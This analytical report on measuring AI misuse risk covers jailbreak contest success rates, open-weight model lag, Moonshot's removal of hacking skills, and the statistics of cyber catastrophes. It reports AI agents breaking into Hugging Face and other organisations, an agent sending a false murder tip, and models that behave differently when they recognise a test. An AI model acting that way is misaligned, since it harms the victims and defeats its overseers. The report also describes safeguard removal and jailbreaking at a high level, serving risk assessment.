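Public contests supply far more attempts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays members of the public to break models whose names it hides. It reports that participants in a contest it ran with the UK institute made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a later total of 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, or 2.8%.

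The two totals cover different sets of models, and the earlier contest had 44 specific targets, all harmful actions by agents, so the difference between the totals doesn't show that models became a fifth safer. The success rate also depends on who takes part. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people who contributed to the later total ever broke a model, so a larger prize that attracted more beginners could lower the rate by itself. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes, so results from before and after then may not be comparable either.

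Comparing attack success rates within one contest is safer than comparing them across contests. In Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would break the weakest model about 70% of the time and the strongest about 3% of the time, while 100 attempts would break the strongest about a quarter of the time.

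Gray Swan also runs the same private tests on each new release, so these tests are the most promising basis for a long time series. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards each cover 54 models. In November 2026, a single attack attempt succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

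### An average across all models in use

With a success rate for every model from the same test, one could calculate an average weighted by use. In this invented example, people use three kinds of model:

| | Share of use | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | 40% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| Older models | 40% | 5% | 2.0 points |
| Unprotected models | 20% | 60% | 12.0 points |
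| All models | 100% | | 14.4% |

The unprotected models have a fifth of the use but contribute more than four fifths of the average. This limits what the newest model's developer can achieve:

| Change | New average |
|---|---|
| The newest model's success rate halves | 14.2% |
| The newest and older models become unbreakable | 12.0% |
| A twentieth of all use moves from the newest model to unprotected ones | 17.4% |
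| Half the use of unprotected models moves to the newest model | 8.5% |

The developer in the first row could truthfully announce that its model had become twice as hard to break, but the average would hardly change. A small shift in which models people use would worsen it by fifteen times as much.

The formula calls for each model's share of attacks rather than its share of use, and the two may differ because attackers may not use the same models as everyone else. If attackers made 10% of their attempts on the newest model, 20% on older ones and 70% on unprotected ones, the average success rate would be 43.1%, three times the average weighted by share of use. Nobody knows the real shares, partly because nobody sees attacks people carry out with models on their own computers.

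### Attackers who can choose their model

The average applies to an attacker who picks a model at random, with probability proportional to its weight in the average, but a sensible attacker will look for the weakest model. FAR.AI argues that the whole ecosystem's security therefore depends greatly on its most vulnerable leading models.

In its own results, a universal jailbreak cost at least $7,000 on average across the four models, but an attacker free to choose among them would pay $58, or $24 for help with hacking alone. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times as hard to break, the attacker would still pay $58. If the developer of Grok matched the best safeguards, the price would rise to $278. It would reach $14,000 only if Google also matched them.

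In the invented example, an attacker who can choose which model to attack succeeds 60% of the time, whatever happens to the other models. If half of all attackers can choose freely and the rest are spread across models like ordinary users, the overall success rate is the midpoint of 60% and 14.4%, or 37.2%. The average becomes less informative as attackers become freer to switch models.

But the model that is easiest to attack may not be capable enough for what an attacker wants to do. A scammer who wants polite emails can use almost any model. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended bank may prefer a 1% chance of help from an excellent model to a 60% chance of help from a poor one. The minimum should therefore be taken separately for each kind of harm, and only over models capable enough to contribute to it.

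Strong safeguards on the leading models are therefore valuable, but only temporarily. The UK AI Security Institute expects any given capability to become cheaper to build over time, which makes it harder to ensure that every model with that capability is well protected. The safeguards give governments and companies time to prepare before a poorly protected model catches up. The length of that delay would also be useful to measure, and it depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones.

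### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has made one of the few attempts to track models from many developers together. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

For each area, Concordia runs benchmarks of a model's capabilities and safety. The safety benchmarks include tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists 31 kinds of jailbreak and answers honestly. The risk index reflects both the capability score and the safety score, so a model with poor safeguards gets a high index if it is highly capable but may not if it is weak.

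Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index any model had reached had risen over the previous year in all four areas:

| Area | Rise in the record index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Hacking | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

The highest index recorded so far fits the argument about the weakest model, since one dangerous model is enough to set it. But this measure can never fall, even if every developer fixed its safeguards. The highest index among models still available would be more useful, because it could fall when a developer withdrew or repaired the worst one.

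The indices of GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout, while those of DeepSeek and Qwen models rose and then fell in three of the four areas. Models that reason at length before answering scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety, so their indices could rise without any safeguard getting worse.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true because capability can grow faster than safeguards improve.

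However, the August figures came just after Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. The severalfold rise, which followed increases of 17% to 50%, could reflect a sudden gain in capability, a change in the scale, or both. Telling these apart would require scores for the same older models under both versions. An index also has no natural unit, so a threefold rise does not mean that expected harm tripled.

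Because the indices are not weighted by use, they are best read as a warning about what is available to attackers and cannot be used to measure aggregate risk.

Concordia also does paid work for a developer it monitors. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on the result. These terms were sensible, but an evaluator that hopes for more commissions still has some reason to avoid offending its clients.

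### Tests that stop working

A fixed test becomes less informative as developers learn to pass it. If they train their models to resist a published list of attacks, the success rate of those attacks can fall to zero while new ones work as well as ever. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data, but even a private test becomes outdated as attackers develop new methods.

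Capability tests, which feed into indices like Concordia's, have the opposite problem, because models reach the top of the scale. The best score on one test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in the year before Concordia's first report, leaving little room to record further gains. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage hacking challenges. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest one the institute had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

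Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, so their behaviour under test may not match their behaviour elsewhere.

Attackers also improve, so an hour of expert work achieves more over time. Suppose a team needs two hours to break a model this year. Next year, the same team needs six hours to break the model's successor, but only one hour to break the old model again. For attackers of equal skill, the successor is six times as hard to break. Comparing this year's two hours with next year's six would show only a threefold increase, because the team has become twice as fast.

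The sixfold improvement more fairly measures the developer's work, while the threefold one is closer to the change in risk, since real attackers have presumably been learning too. To calculate both, testers would need access to the old model with its original filters and monitors, so developers would have to keep these after replacing them for everyone else.

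## Tracking the spread of open-weight models

Filters, monitoring and account bans work only while a model runs on servers that a provider controls. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they ask it, ban them, or fix a weakness that a tester finds later. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the developer cannot recall the copies either. Private copies therefore raise the use-weighted attack success rate and give banned users a model they can use without any provider noticing.

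Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can still refuse requests. The blog post *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash would not explain how to build a pipe bomb when its Chinese developer, Zhipu, ran it. The post also reports that less than two weeks after the model's release, a group called DeAlignAI was offering a copy with the refusals removed. According to DeAlignAI, that copy refused nothing on a standard test of harmful requests.

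Five measures track how far such models have spread:

| Measure | How to take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lag behind closed models | Find when a closed model first reached the open model's score | Depends on the test |
| Downloads | Read the counter on a site that shares models | Ignores what people do with the copies |
| Altered versions | Count published copies that name the model as their origin | Misses copies that people alter privately |
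| Share of use | Compare the text that hosts of open models process with the closed providers' totals | Misses private computers |
| Hardware needed | Find the cheapest machine that can run a model above a fixed score | Attackers can rent a machine instead |

### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. The lag for each major open model is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score and the day the open model's weights became public.

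| Model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag shows no clear trend across these releases, which span more than two years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the end of that period, was about as far behind at its release as Llama 3.1 had been at its own.

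An open model's lag is smallest on the day of its release and grows until another open model overtakes it. No open model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, 29 days after its release, so its lag had grown to 93 days. If a new open model arrived every four months and was always two months behind at release, the lag would climb from two months to six before each new release, and average four. Epoch AI found an average of four months for January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about three months as its estimate from October 2025.

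A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in ability. The research group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

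2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If progress sped up so that task length doubled every 2.2 months, the same lag would mean that the best closed models could complete tasks four times as long as open-weight models could. The difference between what attackers can download and what the best closed models can do can therefore grow even when the lag stays constant.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Even for a single open-weight model, the measured lag behind closed models can vary by a factor of two. After Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking and overall ability. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on an Artificial Analysis index.

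| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model that it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's longer simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

The most useful lag depends on the harm. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps in a row, so the seven-month lag is more relevant to that crime than the four-month one. The lag in general ability is an unreliable substitute for either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models in hacking than overall. But Epoch AI found that its successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with an average lag of four months in general ability.

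Open models appear to lag less on tests whose questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles a new problem.

The trend also depends on the test. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. But on the Artificial Analysis index, the gap was widest a month earlier, at nearly ten months, and shrank to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. One could therefore argue either that open models have fallen further behind since that winter or that they have nearly caught up. Because no single benchmark stays useful for the whole period, the research firm SemiAnalysis uses different benchmarks for different eras in its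 own comparison.

Small differences in score can also mean large differences in time, because the best closed score rises in steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and Amazon Ergo scored 323, a 14-point difference that puts them 84 days apart.

### Downloads, altered copies and hardware

Download counts are easy to collect but are a poor measure of danger, and ranking models by them can put the less dangerous one first. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the developer of Kimi K3, had only a tenth as many downloads from the website Hugging Face as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age. Yet it scored about twice as high as DeepSeek-R1 on both of CAISI's hacking tests.

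Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. A hosting company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, while a programmer's automated testing system may download the same model every night.

Most altered copies of a model are harmless, such as those compressed to fit on a laptop or adapted to another language. A count would be more informative if it covered only copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. The time until the first such copy appears is also useful, since it shows how long the original refusals protected anyone.

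Hardware limits who can run a model privately. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, over 40 times the memory of a high-end graphics card for home computers. GLM-5.3-Flash is much smaller, and jyn estimates that a machine able to run it costs $5,000 to $15,000. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

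New abilities therefore spread in two steps. After some months, they reach anyone who can rent or buy a powerful server, and within about a year they reach people with a good home computer. The difference matters for safeguards because a company that rents out servers can at least close a customer's account.

### What a delay is worth

If nobody can get past the safeguards on closed models and open models catch up after six months, every dangerous ability still reaches criminals, six months late. That delay reduces harm in the long run only if defenders use it to prepare.

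In an invented example, a new hacking ability lets criminals cause 100 harms a month. Defenders take six months to fix half the flaws it exploits, after which criminals cause 50 harms a month.

| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, defenders start at once | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Perfect safeguards, defenders start at once | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Perfect safeguards, defenders wait for the first attacks | 0 | 600 | 600 |
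| Safeguards that stop 90% of harm, defenders start at once | 60 | 300 | 360 |

In the third row, defenders don't use the delay, so everything in the first row happens six months later. The fourth row is encouraging for developers of closed models, since imperfect safeguards still provide most of the benefit. But if the lag fell to three months, there would be 600 harms in the year instead of 300, even with perfect safeguards.

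The lag between open-weight and frontier models seems to be falling for hacking. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare, and adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

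In April 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, to try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic describes it as the first model that could create sophisticated, complete attacks on software by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

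The head start was therefore about four months, shorter than Epoch AI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking. An open model can reproduce one worrying ability while still being well behind on a broader set of tests.

Defenders found the 10,000 flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches people's computers. Publishing a fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on the web browser Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read a victim's files and stolen their saved passwords just by getting them to load a web page.

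Measuring how well defenders used a delay would require four dates for each serious flaw: when somebody found it, when the developer fixed it, when most users installed the fix, and when an open model could first exploit it. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws and fix 800 before a capable open model appears, but only 500 of the fixes have reached most users by then. Half of the flaws are fixed for most users, but counting fixes alone would give 80%.

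A direct test would also include systems whose flaws nobody had listed. With permission, testers could keep copies of the software that 100 hospitals and small firms run. If a closed model broke into 60 of the copies in January, and an open model of equal ability broke into 40 updated copies in July, defenders would have gained something from the six-month delay.

The fourth date is hard to pin down because abilities arrive gradually. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and a criminal may need only one success. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success against a real company would probably be rarer.

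### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

A developer can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of an open model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier recounts that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in the training data and security problems among the model's practice tasks. It removed both from the release version and kept the general coding tasks.

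Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and a copy of the program. It passed if, within three attempts, it made the program run code of the attacker's choice.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
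| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but eliminated only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The release gave anyone with a large enough server a model far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous one.

Moonshot argues that releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro did not extend what AI can do for hackers, because the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, it was also behind DeepSeek's model, which people could already download, although the unfiltered version would have been ahead. The argument is fair for a single release, but as a general rule it would allow open models to become more dangerous whenever closed ones do. It also depends on criminals already being able to use the closed models.

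The 81% is not the chance of breaking into a real system. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it failed to run code of its choice on any of them. The best closed models succeeded on about 20.

Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released. Others could train it on the removed material, since security research is easy to find online. Removing data should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the skill. But Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of the skill despite the removal, so an attacker would have little to restore.

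Testers could find out how much protection the removal provides by training the released model on security data with budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, then repeating Moonshot's test. If $1,000 brought the score back to 90.5%, the removal would have protected hardly anyone. If it took $100,000, the removal would at least stop amateurs, until one well-funded group published its improved copy.

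### Whether open weights add harm

Supporters of open models say the models help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Moonshot says open models can help people check old software that security experts rarely review.

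Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. Each is probably right about some defenders, since a technology company with its own security engineers can use a new model immediately, while a small clinic has to wait for its suppliers. National cyber data show the same division, as large companies became safer while small ones became less safe.

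How much an open model helps defenders depends largely on whether they could get the same help from a closed one. Anthropic's selected partners could, so an open model adds little for them. It may help other defenders a great deal, because a closed model may refuse to help them check whether a flaw is dangerous, which often involves the same work as exploiting it. Attackers with a capable open model also avoid these refusals, so open weights help attackers more than they help defenders with approved access.

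The wider benefits are easier to establish. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, describes a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on their phones without a signal. It also found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored only three points lower. Such competition can lower prices even for people who never use an open model.

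Researchers benefit from being able to examine and alter the weights, though usually not as much as the word "open" suggests. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. None of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined disclosed the training data as fully as the standard definition of open source requires.

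Few of these benefits require expert hacking skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7% on a test of general coding, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer can apparently remove some security material and keep a strong model. The harder trade-off concerns defenders, who want the hacking skill that the developer removes.

The case that open-weight models add harm rests mainly on tests. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox and its weak safeguards are good evidence that open models give criminals abilities they would otherwise have to work harder to get, but the tests don't show how many criminals have used those abilities. The figures on safeguards also come from Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. A lack of recorded attacks would not be reassuring, though, because nobody monitors private copies of the models.

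More downloads don't show whether risk is rising or falling. If a model's downloads double from one million to two million, the new ones may come from students, security teams, criminals or automated testing systems. Ten more criminals would barely change the total, but they could add more harm than all the other users combined, unless they would have carried out the same attacks anyway.

Attack records could provide better evidence. The Firefox experiment suggests looking at real attacks that begin after a developer publishes a fix but before users receive it. Investigators could count these for the year before and the year after GLM-5.3's release, and do the same for kinds of attack the model is bad at. If only those in the first group rose sharply, AI would be a likely cause. To tell whether attackers used open or closed models, police would still need to examine seized computers, and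 closed providers would need to search their logs for the same attacks.

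## Allowing for rare catastrophes

Incident counts, money lost and attack success rates can all improve while the chance of a catastrophe grows, because they mostly reflect common and fairly small events. A catastrophe may have no smaller versions to count. Dividing harm by use doesn't solve this, as Dan Geer explained in *The Denominator*, a 2015 column published by the computing association USENIX. He was replying to Eric Jardine's finding that cybercrime looked much less alarming relative to the size of the internet.

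Geer agreed that raw counts mislead and that Jardine was right in principle to compare what went wrong with what could have. But digital systems are too complex for anyone to count everything that could go wrong. Even a perfect count would not help much if losses have a fat tail, because most days could keep getting better while a few became worse than ever. Geer quoted Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, as saying that nuclear bombs explode less often than ordinary shells but are not safer.

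### A disaster missed by luck

The Nimda virus appeared on 18 September 2001. Earlier viruses had each used one method of attack, but Nimda used five and spread faster than any virus before it. It also installed a back door on the computers it infected, which made them easy to break into again.

An older virus, E911, was still available online. It made a computer's modem repeatedly dial 911, the American emergency number, and most people still reached the internet by modem. Unlike an ordinary call, a 911 call stayed connected until the dispatcher hung up, so enough false calls could block every line.

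Geer argues that if someone had thought to send E911 through Nimda's back doors, Americans would have woken the next morning to find no emergency service anywhere in the country. He concludes that a long run without a disaster does not make one less likely, only "more surprising when it does come".

The scenario is hypothetical, and a real attack might have blocked only some cities. But no count of incidents from that week would have shown how close the two viruses came to causing something much worse.

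### Losses that the economy absorbed

The best evidence against Geer's pessimism is a dataset of cyber catastrophes compiled by Tom Johansmeyer, who researches cyber insurance. It covers events that affected many victims and cost at least $800 million. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* counts 25 from 1998 to 2024, with total losses of $326.4 billion, an average of $13.1 billion each. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times as much as cyber catastrophes over the same period, according to War on the Rocks.

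The losses also seem to have shrunk. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events and finds that 82% of the losses came before 2005. No event since 2009 has reached the average for the whole period.

*Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025) adds a reason to expect cyber losses to stay limited: people can often reverse the damage. After Hurricane Ida, tens of thousands of sites needed physical repair, whereas a company can restore many computers from backups. This argument is stronger than one based on the historical record because it doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. But it applies only to harms that can be reversed. Engineers could have restored the 911 service, but they couldn't have brought back the people who died waiting for an ambulance, and nobody could take back an engineered disease after its release.

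Scott objects that the dataset omits the SolarWinds spying campaign. One analysis put the cost of responding to it at $100 billion, more than any event in the dataset cost. Johansmeyer also excludes attacks on single companies, such as the breach at the credit agency Equifax, which cost the company over $1.7 billion.

The cost estimates are weak too, as Johansmeyer admits. Many come from popular articles and company blogs. Two viruses from 2003 and 2004, SoBig and MyDoom, account for about 41% of the total in the 2026 version. Published estimates for MyDoom range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion, and Johansmeyer chose $38 billion. If the early figures are exaggerated, cyber catastrophes have been even more manageable, but have declined less, than Johansmeyer says.

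The decline also depends on the figure for NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017. Johansmeyer used the White House's estimate of $10 billion and rejected one of $57 billion as an outlier. Adjusted for inflation, the higher figure would make NotPetya the most expensive event in the dataset.

The dataset allows a rough test of whether losses have a natural limit. In 2025 dollars, 22 of the events cost at least $1 billion, ten cost at least $10 billion and none cost $100 billion. If the number had kept falling by the same proportion with each tenfold rise in cost, four or five events would have reached $100 billion, so their absence suggests a limit. But researchers probably missed many of the smaller events. If so, the true number falls faster as cost rises, and the absence of a $100 billion event is less surprising. Adding SolarWinds would further weaken the case for a limit.

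The dataset also includes Nimda, at about $3 billion, but that figure excludes the harm the virus nearly made possible.

### What four clean years allow

A record without catastrophes is some evidence of safety, but simple mathematics shows how little. Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

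e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper limit on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 27 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT roughly four years ago. Four years without a catastrophe would still be compatible with three catastrophes every four years, and also with one every thousand years, because 0.75 per year is only an upper limit on the rate. Observers would need 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a rate above one per hundred years.

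Whether the record is free of AI catastrophes depends on what counts as one. If the strike on an Iranian primary school, which reportedly involved AI targeting, is included, there has been one in four years, and the limit rises to about 1.2 catastrophes a year.

The rate is also unlikely to be constant while use is growing. Suppose use doubles every year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8, and the risk per unit stays the same. Four years without a catastrophe then cover 15 units, so the upper limit is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 catastrophes per unit. The next year will have 16 units, so the limit for that year is 3.2 catastrophes. Accounting for growth in use makes the record less reassuring about the coming year, which will have more use than the previous four combined.

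### How one event reverses a falling average

A fat tail makes trends in total losses unreliable as well. In an invented example, losses follow a simple power law in which events ten times as large are ten times as rare:

| Size of each event | Frequency | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 a year | $1 billion |
| $10 million | 100 a year | $1 billion |
| $100 million | 10 a year | $1 billion |
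| $1 billion | Once a year | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | Once in 10 years | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | Once in 100 years | $1 billion |

The expected loss is $6 billion a year. But in about nine years out of ten, neither of the two largest events happens, and recorded losses are around $4 billion. If the table went on forever, each new row would add another $1 billion to the expected loss, and there would be no finite average. Geer thinks cyber losses follow a milder power law, which has a finite average but no finite variance, so past losses are a poor guide to how large losses can be in a bad year.

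Now suppose better safeguards cut the number of events in the first four rows by 10% a year, and a $10 billion event happens in year 5:

| Year | Recorded loss | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 2 | $3.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 3 | $3.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 4 | $2.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 5 | $12.6 billion | $5.3 billion |

The safeguards were still working in year 5, and nothing had made the $10 billion event more likely. An observer would have been wrong to conclude in year 4 that large losses were disappearing, or in year 5 that the safeguards had failed.

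The chance of catastrophe can also rise while recorded incidents and losses fall. Suppose that by year 4 many more companies rely on the same AI model, which doubles the chance of the $100 billion event to one in 50. Recorded incidents and losses are both 27% lower than in year 1, but the expected loss is $5.9 billion, almost the same as in year 1.

### Near misses and precursors

One substitute for counting catastrophes that have not happened is to count near misses. Scott defines these as incidents that chance, rather than systematic prevention, kept from becoming catastrophes.

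The clearest AI candidates are the break-ins of 2026, by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face and by Claude at other organisations in four incidents.

Whether these were near misses depends on what could have happened next. CyberCube, a company that analyses cyber risk, starts from a real event and asks how it might have turned out worse. Investigators could do this for each AI break-in and estimate its chance of becoming a catastrophe. If they put that chance at 1 in 200 for each of Claude's four break-ins, the total would be 0.02 expected catastrophes, which is more informative than a count of zero. If they put it at 1 in 20, the total would be 0.2. There may be little evidence for choosing between the two estimates.

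It can also be hard to separate luck from good design. A spam filter stopped Claude's false murder tip from reaching detectives in Philadelphia. This could count as a safeguard that worked or, because nobody had built the filter to catch AI agents, as a lucky escape. Investigators also have to imagine the disaster that could have happened, and even someone who knew everything about the Nimda worm would have had to remember the E911 emergency call system to do that.

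A precursor is a step towards a catastrophe, whether or not the catastrophe came close to happening. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps these steps for six kinds of risk. For biological weapons, the steps run from a model with dangerous knowledge to the release of a biological agent, and then to mass injury and death. AI companies look for the first of these steps when they test models for dangerous capabilities.

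Testers can observe more of the steps that lead to harm from hacking, as they did when Kimi K3 completed a whole attack on a simulated company network. An incident count could not have provided this warning, because it includes only attacks that have already happened.

However, the test didn't measure how many criminals would try such an attack. Precursors show that an attack is possible, but not how often people will attempt it. They are even less informative about biological weapons, because the next step after someone gains dangerous knowledge may be the catastrophe itself. Some disasters may have no obvious precursor. Chin points out that in complex, tightly connected systems, minor failures can combine into a catastrophe even when each part seems to work as intended.

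### Dependence on a few providers

Measures of concentration show how far a single failure could spread. Trout and colleagues find that three providers account for over 80% of AI deployments, which suggests that one failure could spread widely, but the combined share doesn't show how deployments are divided among the three. The top three would have 81% of a hypothetical market if they had 27% each, or if the largest had 75% and the other two had 3% each. A fault in the largest provider's model would affect nearly three times as many deployments in the second case.

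A better measure is the chance that two deployments picked at random depend on the same provider. This equals the sum of the squares of the providers' shares. If the remaining 19% belongs to many tiny providers, the chance is about 22% in the first market and 56% in the second.

Even this measure leaves out any weaknesses that different companies' models share, and it doesn't show how likely a failure is. A large provider can afford better security than a small one and can repair a fault for all its customers at once, so concentration may make failures rarer as well as larger.

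A failure can spread widely without causing a huge loss. Johansmeyer puts the cost of the worldwide CrowdStrike failure at about $1.7 billion, while another estimate is $5.4 billion. The loss depends on what stops working and for how long. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes a model that estimates the direct damage to the sectors hit first, then the resulting losses in the rest of the economy. Researchers could use a similar model for the failure of a popular AI system if they knew which businesses relied on it.

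### Risk models built from estimates

Risk models combine many small estimates into an estimate of overall risk. Murray and colleagues take one kind of attack and estimate how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They first make these estimates for attackers without AI. Experts then judge how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could pass tests of a given difficulty. The experts are unsure, so they give ranges. A computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times and calculates the total each time, which gives a range for the overall risk.

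*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts fully estimated only ransomware attacks on small firms. Their estimates implied that the best AI of late 2025 increased the yearly damage, and that an AI able to solve every task in two hacking tests would increase it further. The range of plausible damage also widened, because the experts had to guess what attackers would do with abilities that no AI yet had.

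Small errors in such a model can grow quickly. In an invented example, 200 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, every attack has four steps, and each successful attack costs the victim $100,000. If each step works half the time, 125 attacks succeed and the damage is $12.5 million. If each step works 60% of the time, 259 succeed and the damage is $25.9 million. The estimated harm would therefore roughly double if AI raised the success rate of every step by ten percentage points, or if experts overestimated every rate by that amount.

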